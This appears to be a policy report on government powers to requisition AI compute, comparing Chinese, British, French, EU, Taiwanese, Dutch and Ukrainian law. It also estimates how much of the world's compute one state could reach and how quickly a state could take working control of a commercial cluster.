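Chinese military writers want civilian technology to be available in a war. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* reports that a March 2026 analysis in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, argued that civilian technologies, resources and infrastructure can be integrated directly into the combat system. An earlier article in the same newspaper suggested that large AI models could help turn mobilization potential into actual capabilities. These passages treat AI more as a tool for organizing mobilization than as something to requisition, and neither describes calling up chips or data centers.

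Hoffman argues that under this system the state can mobilize Chinese AI models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, whatever their origins. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that China's AI labs have been deeply involved in its military industry. Both can be right, since a company may have legal obligations that the military has never invoked. In that case, the company and its military users would have no experience of working together when the first large demand for compute came.

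China's experience with drones suggests that civilian industrial capacity can be hard to mobilize in wartime. China has about 70% of the world's drone production capacity, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, according to Domino Theory. The difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms accounted for most of the gap. Dong Fang Hong, a Beijing defense think tank, warned that resources are only potential ones if the state can't quickly identify, organize and legally allocate them.

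Local governments in China backed a rush of data center projects in the early 2020s, partly to attract investment and meet national targets, and many of the centers struggled to find customers. In July 2025 Reuters reported that these data centers were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Idle machines are easier to requisition because they have fewer tenants to displace. But many of the sites are small or far from users, and the local governments that paid for them want the revenue and recognition.

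Differences in hardware make pooling harder still. Programmers usually write AI software for Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA tools, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a different system, CANN. Moving a training program from one to the other can take skilled engineers weeks or longer, and a run that mixes the two may go at the speed of the slower chips. *AI 2027* predicted much the same obstacles in its story about China's national project. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips should reduce China's dependence on Nvidia in the long run, but it leaves them with more mixed equipment in the meantime.

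Some evidence suggests that distance matters less for linking data centers than it used to. In December 2025, Chinese media reported that an experimental network about 2,000 kilometers across let separate data centers work together at 98% of the efficiency of a single one. But the developers had dedicated links and could prepare each site in advance. Officials who suddenly combined clusters from rival companies would have neither advantage.

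How fast Beijing could act therefore depends on the job. Suppose the People's Liberation Army, like the Pentagon in the earlier example, needed 20,000 chips for 60 days to search software for flaws. It could sign an ordinary contract with a state carrier, which could divide the work among several sites. Officials might also ask a private cloud company to help, and few executives would refuse. If the carrier had enough free capacity and the software was ready, the chips could be running within days, and the government wouldn't need to invoke the requisition laws.

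A single training run on 100,000 chips would be much harder. Dozens of half-empty local data centers would be little use, so the government would have to turn to one of the few companies with a cluster that large. It could get both the machines and the staff by telling the company to do the training itself. That would avoid most of the technical problems of pooling, but the company would have to put its own products on hold until the run ended.

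## What comparable powers do other governments have?

British and French laws, like China's, let the government requisition almost any property in an emergency, including data centers. Taiwan can mobilize industry and technical staff together. The European Union's own powers are much weaker and barely cover cloud services. Two governments have recently intervened in whole companies. In 2022 Ukraine took shares in five strategic companies, and in 2025 a Dutch minister gained a veto over a Chinese-owned chipmaker's decisions.

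| Country and law | When it applies | What the state can take or order | Who decides | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that threatens serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Any property | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | The act doesn't guarantee it, but human rights law usually requires it |
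| France: Defense Code | A present or foreseeable threat to the nation, or an urgent defense need | Any person, property or service | The Council of Ministers, or the prime minister in urgent cases | The state covers direct and certain losses |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | A minister thinks it necessary in preparation for emergencies | Orders that keep goods available | Any minister | None announced in the Nexperia case |
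| Taiwan: All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | War, imminent war or a grave emergency | Materials, facilities and skilled workers | The president, by emergency decree | Compensation in exercises; a decree could set wartime terms |
| Ukraine: law on taking property under martial law | Martial law or a state of emergency | Private property, including shares | The military command | Full value, possibly years later |

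### Britain

The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. Under Part 2 of the Act, these regulations can provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)", which plainly covers a data center and the chips inside it.

The threshold is harder to meet. An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and the need for new regulations must be urgent. A cyberattack that cut off a region's electricity would probably qualify, but a rival country's progress in AI probably wouldn't. The minister must also declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

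The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new ones, so holding a cluster for 90 days would take three sets. The regulations can't ban strikes or impose prison terms longer than three months, so they give the government limited power over unwilling engineers.

The words "with or without compensation" worried some members of Parliament. As TheyWorkForYou's *New clause 3* records, the Liberal Democrat Richard Allan tried in committee to add a clause on compensation, but the final act does not include one. The European Convention on Human Rights gives owners, including companies, some protection. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1986 that taking property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value is normally disproportionate.

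No British government is known to have used these powers, even during the Covid pandemic, when ministers relied on public health laws. Scottish Government guidance describes them as a last resort, with a presumption against their use.

British ministers have an older power under the royal prerogative, the authority that the Crown holds without an act of Parliament. They used it in 1982 to requisition merchant ships for the Falklands War, including the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2*. A government might claim the same authority over computers in a war, but the courts have held since 1920 that ministers can't use the prerogative to avoid the limits of a statute on the same subject.

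Parliament can also create a new power quickly. On April 12, 2025, it passed a law in a single day that let the business secretary direct how steel companies used their plants. The Chinese company Jingye, which owned British Steel, had been preparing to close the last two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. If a company disobeyed, officials could enter the site by force and run the equipment themselves, though the law didn't transfer ownership. Nothing in Britain's constitution would prevent a similar law for data centers, so gaps in existing statutes protect companies less there than in the United States.

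A more general law may follow. The UK government's 2025 defense review recommended a Defence Readiness Bill with powers to mobilize industry if a crisis turned into a conflict, according to the House of Lords Library. Defense minister Luke Pollard said in a written answer that the bill could also help protect critical infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government left the bill out of the legislative program it announced in May 2026 (Forces News, *'Deeply disappointing'*). On June 1, Pollard told Parliament that consultation with industry was under way (Westminster Brief, *Defence Readiness Legislation*, 2026). In its later Defence Investment Plan, the government promised the bill before the next election, UK Defence Journal reports. There is no published text yet, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover computing.

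### France

France rewrote its requisition law in August 2023. The old rules for military requisitions dated from 1877 and listed things like lodging, food and boats. Dupont (2024), in *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*, explains that the new rules depend on the kind of threat.

France's Council of Ministers, which the president chairs, can authorize requisitions when there is a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to national life, the population, the country's territory or its institutions. It can also do so to meet France's defense commitments to other countries. In urgent cases, the prime minister can act alone if the interests of national defense justify it, even without a threat to the life of the nation. Both powers cover any person or company, any property and any service.

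A French order could therefore name a cloud company, its chips, its computing service and its engineers, and would avoid most of the arguments about wording that an American seizure would provoke. The example raised in the French parliament was much more modest: recovering a military aircraft damaged at sea when the state couldn't get the equipment in time.

The government should normally seek an agreement first, and a requisition must be proportionate and limited in time. The state pays for all damage that results directly and with certainty from the order, unless the owner caused it. A cloud company could probably get compensation for its costs and for damage to its machines, but compensation for lost customers would be harder to get, as it would be under China's draft law.

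A 2024 decree lets officials prepare by surveying resources, running tests and exercises, and blocking property before they requisition it. The decree doesn't mention compute clusters, but for them this preparation might mean finding out which clusters exist and testing government access to one.

France has seldom used the general requisition power. Dupont lists five decrees since 1961, the latest in July 2022 for rental helicopters to fight forest fires. In January 1991, the government requisitioned Air France's services in case it had to evacuate citizens during the Gulf War. The airline made very few flights under that order because it did most of the work under ordinary charters. When France evacuated its citizens from Ivory Coast in 2004, it again authorized the requisition of airlines, but 5,434 of the 8,332 people who returned flew on 14 state-chartered flights. The power may have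 encouraged the airlines to cooperate, though it's hard to separate its effect from that of payment.

According to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, a 2023 provision also lets the French state make defense contractors and their subcontractors fill its contracts before all others and shorten delivery times. Unlike an American priority order, this applies only to companies that are already part of a defense contract.

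The French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) adds several powers relevant to data centers. The government can now order companies to keep minimum stocks of equipment for the armed forces' digital support, even if they have no arms manufacturing license, which the rule previously required. Officials may place a government commissioner in a company that holds defense contracts. The commissioner can attend board meetings and demand information, but has no vote.

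The same law creates a "state of national security alert" for serious and present threats. The Council of Ministers declares it, and only Parliament can extend it beyond two months. During an alert, the government can vet anyone with physical or remote access to the equipment and networks of companies it designates as essential, which could reduce the risk of remote administrators locking officials out of a data center. The alert adds no new power to requisition a cluster.

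Essential employers must also identify the jobs they can't operate without and tell the people who hold those jobs. In a crisis, the government can require those people to stay in their jobs. They could easily include a data center's senior engineers.

### The European Union

The EU can't requisition a data center. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and its two emergency laws for industry were written to keep goods moving.

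The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has applied since May 29, 2026. If the member states' governments declare an emergency, the European Commission can ask companies to give priority to orders for scarce goods. A company may refuse, but if it accepts, the commitment overrides its other contracts. The requests cover only goods, not services, so they don't appear to include rented compute. The act also excludes semiconductors, which a separate law covers, but it might apply to orders for complete servers.

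The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows compulsion during a declared semiconductor crisis. The Commission can require chip factories with a special EU status, and companies that agreed to the obligation in return for public money, to accept and prioritize orders at a fair price. The act protects them from claims by customers who have to wait. A data center couldn't be given such an order, but it might benefit as a customer because the act treats digital infrastructure as a critical sector. European plants mostly make older chips for cars and industry, not the processors in AI clusters.

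In the fall of 2025, carmakers began running short of simple chips after a decision by one national government. The EU did not declare a semiconductor crisis.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001 covers eight fields, including manpower, economic resources, transport and technology. In peacetime, ministries survey private companies' resources and people with specialist skills. The technology plans are meant to draw on companies and universities as well as public research institutes.

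The 2001 act mainly governs preparation. Mobilization requires an emergency decree, which the president can issue when war has broken out or is imminent, or in a comparable emergency. The decree lapses unless the legislature approves it within 10 days. The president has great freedom over the decree's contents, so it could cover clusters even though the act doesn't mention them.

Taiwan has never mobilized under the act, but during exercises the authorities requisition civilian trucks, boats and construction machinery, along with their operators, and pay compensation. Requisitioning a computing cluster together with its engineers would also make sense. A cluster would take longer to put to use than an excavator, though, because the engineers would first have to move other customers' work off the chips.

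In February 2023 the defense ministry proposed widening the law to strengthen control over the media and information networks during mobilization. It withdrew the draft within about two weeks, after critics said it threatened free speech.

### The Dutch order to Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company. Most of its silicon wafers come from factories in Germany and the United Kingdom. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The wafer factories and these plants can't operate for long without each other.

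In September 2025 the Dutch government received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and production capacity to a foreign company he controlled. The ministry also believed there were plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. On September 25, Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans decided in principle to intervene, according to a government timeline on 1848, a Dutch political information service. He issued the order on September 30, after consulting the prime minister and several colleagues.

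His authority came from the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The act allows orders "in preparation for emergencies", according to a written question in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house. The questioner asked which emergency Karremans had in mind. On its face, the wording doesn't require an emergency to have begun, so a minister can act much earlier than under the British law.

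The order let Karremans block or reverse decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future in Europe or the supply of chips (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). For up to a year, the company could not freely change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff (Loyens & Loeff, *Government intervention*). Ordinary production and exports were to continue. Nexperia could file an objection (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), but an appeal to the courts would not suspend the order (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia*, 2025).

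Karremans rejected reports that the state had taken control. In a second letter, in November, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs compared the state's role to that of a supervisor. That is a fair description of the order alone, which let the minister block actions but not appoint managers or tell the factories what to make.

On October 1, the day after the order, several Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate the company. The Dutch state joined the case to explain its concerns. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the company's shares to an administrator. The owner kept title to the shares but lost its majority of votes.

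The government insists that the two proceedings were separate. The court agrees, and *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, its account of a February 2026 ruling, states that the minister's order played no role in that decision. Still, the two steps together gave Dutch institutions much more influence than either would have alone, because the minister could prevent a transfer of technology and a court-appointed director could run the company.

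China responded on October 4 by requiring export licenses for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Before the dispute, about 70% of the company's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Some customers had to stop production. The Chinese business stopped following instructions from headquarters, and in late October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

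Talks between China and the United States led to an announcement on November 1 that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. He called the suspension a constructive step in the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between sites. The order's one-year limit passed at the end of September 2026, though the suspension leaves some doubt about how to count the time.

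The court's measures outlasted the Dutch government's order: in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech is suing in China for 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion). A Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries at Wingtech's request, as Evertiq reported in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). By September, Nexperia's Chinese business had found other wafer suppliers and restarted work at Dongguan.

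On November 11, 2026, the Dutch court ordered Wingtech and the Chinese business not to interfere with Nexperia's operations (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). Penalties could reach €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed officials plan to find out whether investors would buy a stake in the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

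The Dutch intervention probably kept the European factories and their technology in Europe, which was its main purpose. It also caused Nexperia to lose a large part of its business. The company recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses in its 2025 accounts after losing control of the five Chinese subsidiaries, against revenue of $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

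A similar order to a cloud company could stop it from selling a cluster, shipping its chips abroad or moving model weights to a foreign affiliate. The order wouldn't give the government any computing time, and it wouldn't bind staff in another country, who would be subject to that country's government.

### Ukraine's wartime takings

On November 6, 2022, about eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's supreme military command took the privately held shares in five companies for the state and put the defense ministry in charge of them. Motor Sich made aircraft engines, AvtoKrAZ made trucks, and Zaporizhtransformator made electrical transformers. Ukrnafta produced oil, and Ukrtatnafta refined oil.

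The legal basis was a 2012 law on taking property under martial law. It requires full compensation, but the state can take the property first and pay within five budget years after martial law ends. Officials said the shares might also be returned to their owners then. An owner in the United States could also expect to wait for payment, but the wait would not depend on how long the war lasted.

Taking shares has a practical advantage over taking equipment. The company keeps its contracts, permits, bank accounts and employees, and the new shareholder can replace the management without listing every machine. Ukrnafta had a new chief executive within days. Loyalty was also a concern at Motor Sich, because the security service had detained the company's honorary president on suspicion of helping Russia two weeks before the state took the shares.

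Russian missiles had knocked out Ukrtatnafta's refinery at Kremenchuk that spring, so acquiring the company did not give the state a working refinery. Where a company's plant still worked, the government gained the authority to decide what the plant made and for whom.

Taking shares to control a data center would be most useful if one local company owned the chips, employed the engineers and held the passwords. Many clusters are not organized that way. A government that took the shares of a foreign cloud company's local subsidiary might own a building and a lease, while the parent company abroad still controlled the software that ran the machines.

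## How much of the world's AI compute is within one government's reach?

In a severe emergency, the US government could probably use between a tenth and two-fifths of the world's AI compute. The range is wide because nobody publishes how much American capacity sits in large sites or serves essential users. China's government has broader legal powers but far less compute to use them on. Clusters abroad are harder for any government to claim, because the country where the cluster is located and the country where its owner is based each control things the other needs.

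### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of compute by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second.

A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total.

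Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its figures show OpenAI and Anthropic owning very little of the compute they use. Its Chinese category covers companies based in China, whether or not the state owns them, and excludes smuggled chips. The figures count most chips when the vendor delivers them, which can be months before the chips are in use.

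The largest sites belong to five different companies. The table uses a late-2026 list from Epoch AI. Power means the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
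| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. The 100,000 B200 chips in the earlier compensation example equal about 250,000, or a quarter of Abilene.

### Where the chips are

Location is harder to measure than ownership. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, and China had 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Both figures are old given how fast the industry is growing, with the biggest American companies spending about $670 billion on clusters in 2026 alone.

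Newer data covers individual sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its site database included 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, partly because Epoch AI is still expanding its coverage of other countries, so dividing the database by country would overstate the US share. Liang reported that only three of the 60 or so largest sites in July were in China. On a slightly different list from Epoch AI, the largest site outside the US was DayOne's 473-megawatt campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, which ranked in the top five by power.

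Ownership and location give a government different kinds of power. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the Chinese government can give orders to the tenant but has no authority over the building. If an American company owns those chips, the US government can give orders to the owner, and the Malaysian government can send police to the site.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% as much as Colossus 2 in the United States.

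Huawei doesn't publish the number of chips, so researchers estimated it from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. Moving fans and water vapor showed which buildings were running. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs.

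Each step adds uncertainty, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison also changes as Colossus 2 grows. The 7% figure is consistent with a list that put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, but using the table's 1.48 million would reduce it to 5.5%. With either number, the gap between the estimate and Colossus 2 is much larger than the error in the estimate.

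Chips, rather than electricity, limit Horinger's compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or about two and a half times as much per unit of compute as Colossus 2. Huawei has less efficient chips and fewer of them, mainly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Among the Chinese sites they examined, Cottier and Bye found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Beijing took all three sites, it would have perhaps 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Colossus 2. Even the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 equal only about 690,000 H100s. Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips, so these figures do not cover the whole national stock, but they suggest that a shortage of chips limits Beijing more than its laws do.

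### A cluster in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build what The Cipher Brief describes as the largest AI campus outside the United States. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls the emerging relationship "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology.

Suppose an American cloud company runs 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in an Emirati company's building near Abu Dhabi. The UAE controls the land, electricity, cooling water and foreign engineers' visas, and its police could occupy the site within hours. The United States has authority over the cloud company, whose staff hold the administrator credentials and maintain the software. It also controls export licenses for new chips and many spare parts.

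If the UAE seized the site, the parent company could cancel the local accounts within minutes. The Emirati government would still have the machines and could try to install new software, but it would need engineers who knew how, as well as replacement parts. In 2024 Meta reported 220 faults in chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 25 faults a day. Many faults need only a restart, but a cluster without replacement parts would gradually shrink.

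If Washington wanted the same chips, it could order the parent company to give the Pentagon an account, without sending anyone into the building. The UAE could respond by cutting off the power. Either government could therefore stop the cluster, but would need the other's consent to count on running it for long. The United States is in a stronger position for a short job, because the Emirati authorities might not know that the Pentagon was the new customer.

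The two governments can settle some of this in advance. The United States attached security and reporting requirements when it approved recent chip exports to Saudi Arabia, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* considers which AI assets can be located in which countries, and under what conditions. A company might answer customers' questions from Abu Dhabi but keep its newest model's weights in Texas, so that a seizure in Abu Dhabi would yield the chips but not that model. Brookings also warns that adversaries may target data centers to harm a rival, a risk that exists even if the host and home states agree completely.

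### What Washington can order a foreign subsidiary to do

American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and Title I of the Defense Production Act has no clear provision extending it abroad. A priority order addressed to an American company's Emirati subsidiary would therefore probably not bind the subsidiary. The government could instead order computing time from the American parent, which could choose to supply it from abroad. This is an inference, since no court is known to have considered such an order.

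Some other American laws reach further abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in response to valid legal demands, even when they store it in another country. Since 2012, sanctions on Iran have covered foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control, and the parent company is liable for violations. Neither law would let the government use a subsidiary's chips, because the CLOUD Act covers access to data and the sanctions forbid transactions.

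U.S. export controls still apply to chips after they are exported. Under Commerce Department rules, transferring an American chip to a new user within a foreign country can require a license. If the UAE seized the cluster without one, Commerce could treat the seizure as a violation and forbid companies from servicing the machines.

In 1982, the US and French governments gave the French subsidiary of an American company opposite orders, and it followed the French one. President Reagan had extended a ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so Dresser, a Texas company, told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. The French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them, and the first three were on a Soviet ship within days. The US government then cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology, but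 lifted the restrictions that November.

France got what it wanted because the compressors were already finished and on French soil. An AI cluster needs passwords, repairs and software for as long as it runs, so the same American punishment would do more damage to a host government that wanted to use the cluster.

### What an investment treaty gives the owner

An investment treaty lets a foreign company take a government to international arbitration instead of that government's courts. Bahrain and Oman have made this commitment to the United States, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no bilateral investment treaty with it. An American company could try to own its Emirati site through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the UAE, such as the United Kingdom, or put an arbitration clause in its contract with the host government.

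The United States' 2012 model treaty requires prompt payment of fair market value for an expropriation. A separate provision covers requisition by a government's forces or authorities during a war or civil unrest, and entitles the owner to the property's return, compensation, or both. But another clause lets each government take measures that *it considers* necessary for its essential security. A host state that seized a cluster during a war would certainly invoke that clause, and arbitrators would have little room to reject its judgment.

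Winning a treaty claim doesn't guarantee quick payment. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips' oil projects in 2007. The company had invested through Dutch subsidiaries, so it was able to use Venezuela's investment treaty with the Netherlands to win about $8.7 billion in 2019, but it then spent years trying to collect. Collecting from a Gulf state would be easier because it has large investments abroad. Still, a treaty mainly determines who bears the cost of a seizure, since arbitrators have no means of physically recovering the chips.

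### Can anyone locate or disable the chips remotely?

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, and there is no public evidence that it or the US government can turn off a chip that a customer already has. The chips don't need to contact Nvidia to work. But the cloud company controls the software used to run them, so it can shut down the machines, delete the tools that assign jobs, or destroy the keys to encrypted files. Someone with physical possession of the machines, enough time and the right skills can undo all of this, except that nobody can recover properly encrypted data without the key.

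Manufacturers can build products so that they can be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. A similar lock in AI chips would help the manufacturer's home state stop a foreign government from using them, but it would also create a target for hackers and give customers a reason to buy from another supplier.

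Location checks are closer to ordinary use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. In late 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data center owners monitor their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks on exported chips.

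These checks are meant to catch smuggling and would be little help against a requisition, because a chip that the UAE had seized would still be in Abu Dhabi, where its license required it to be. The owner would learn more from losing access to the chips or from a change in the work they were doing.

### An estimate for the United States

No one has published a figure for how much compute a government could redirect. The calculation below starts with the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 and multiplies them by a year's growth. The low case uses the 2.6-fold annual increase from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and the high case uses the long-run rate of 3.3 times a year from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The percentages applied after that are assumptions.

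| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Operating worldwide, end of 2026 | 41.6 million | 52.8 million |
| Located in the United States | 60%, or 25.0 million | 75%, or 39.6 million |
| In large sites | 40% of that, or 10.0 million | 70% of that, or 27.7 million |
| Not needed for essential services | 50% of that, or 5.0 million | 80% of that, or 22.2 million |
| Not under foreign control | 90% of that, or 4.5 million | 98% of that, or 21.7 million |
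| Share of world compute | 11% | 41% |

The world total may be too low. Liang's article lists roughly 60 sites with 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 44 million as early as July. But that list included sites under construction, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing. The final percentages don't depend on the world total, because it cancels out.

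For location, the high case keeps the 75% share from 2025, and the low case assumes that other countries have since built faster. The range for large sites is a judgment based on Epoch AI's site database, which covers nearly half of the world's compute and is mostly American. If a government could split its work among small sites, it could reach more compute than the table suggests.

The allowance for essential services is the least certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. The low case exempts all compute that serves users. The high case exempts only a fifth of capacity, assuming that hospitals, banks and public agencies need their AI services but most other users could wait longer for responses.

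Foreign control matters little in the United States. The government has legal authority over foreign companies' clusters on American soil, and the deduction for foreign control only allows for administrators abroad who might refuse to cooperate. It could be the largest deduction in a country where foreign cloud companies own most of the clusters. The table leaves out American companies' clusters overseas, some of which the government could use through the parent companies for as long as the host states allowed it.

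The low case combines several assumptions that reduce the estimate, and the high case combines several that raise it, so the true share is probably between them. Even the high case is below the half of world compute that one project pools in *AI 2027*, a figure that also includes American companies' sites abroad.

The low case is slightly less than the capacity of the five largest American sites. A president who wanted about a tenth of the world's compute might be able to get it through orders to five companies, without a national rationing system. Those companies would have to move or drop their customers, including some whose services the low case is meant to protect.

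The same method gives a much smaller result for China. If China still had 15% of the world's compute, as in early 2025, the high-case deductions would leave about 8% of the world total within its government's reach. If its share had fallen to 5%, the low-case deductions would leave about 1%. China's many small sites and incompatible chips make the 8% figure hard to achieve.

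## How quickly could a state take working control of a commercial cluster?

With a cooperative American operator, the government could probably have a large cluster running its own work in three weeks to two months. If the owners or engineers resisted, it would more likely need six weeks to six months, and it might fail. These are estimates, since nobody has timed such a takeover. Working control means that people acting for the government can start jobs on the chips, keep them running and keep everyone else out. Legal control, which means that an order binds the company, has often taken only a day or two to establish in past seizures.

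The estimates below assume that a cloud company rents 100,000 chips in one American data center to several tenants, and that the Pentagon wants all the chips for a single training run. Ranges without a named source are estimates for this example.

### The order and the passwords

Officials could issue a priority order in one to three days if the work already belonged to an approved defense program. A seizure would take longer because two of the three plant seizure laws apply only after a company defies an order. If the company used the full 15 working days it normally has to reply, the president would have to wait more than three weeks to sign a seizure order. The waiting period for large orders under 50 U.S.C. 3816 would add at least 60 days.

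Officials can serve the order in hours if they know which of the companies at a site such as Abilene should receive it. A company with government contracts usually has staff who handle such orders. In June 2026, Anthropic took about a day to comply with the government's letter about its two models.

Marshals could occupy a data center within hours, but the credentials to run it are harder to get. Administrators use separate accounts for the servers, the network switches, the storage, the cooling controls and the software that assigns jobs. The system that checks their identities often serves the whole company and may run in another state. A cooperative operator could set up a government account in two to seven days, including the time to accept the order, without having to give officials its own passwords.

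A case from San Francisco suggests what could happen if an administrator refused to cooperate. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a city network engineer, wouldn't give his managers the passwords to the network that carried most of the city government's data. The police arrested him, but he didn't give up the passwords until 12 days after first refusing, when the mayor visited him in jail. The network kept running in the meantime, but the city couldn't manage it. A cloud company could have dozens of administrators and far more systems than the one network Childs ran.

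Without the passwords, technicians could reset the machines by hand. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If each reset took 20 minutes, 50 technicians would need about ten working days to reset them all. They would then have to reconfigure the network and reinstall the management software, possibly without the operator's records. Getting administrator access could therefore take one to six weeks after officials entered the building.

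### Moving the tenants out

A tenant with a training run can leave quickly. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved state of a run takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit connection can copy in about 20 minutes. The tenant's stored data may be much larger. Ten petabytes would take more than nine days to copy over the same connection, although officials could leave the data in place and lock it. Tenants that serve the public are harder to move, because they need other chips before they can switch these off. One to three weeks seems reasonable for clearing the cluster, whether or not the operator cooperates. A hostile government could clear it faster by letting the tenants lose their work.

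The best evidence on how quickly a willing owner can hand over a cluster comes from a commercial deal. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic said it would have access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". SpaceX's securities filing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity "ramping in May and June". In *Colossus 1* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1, but nobody has published the date it started.

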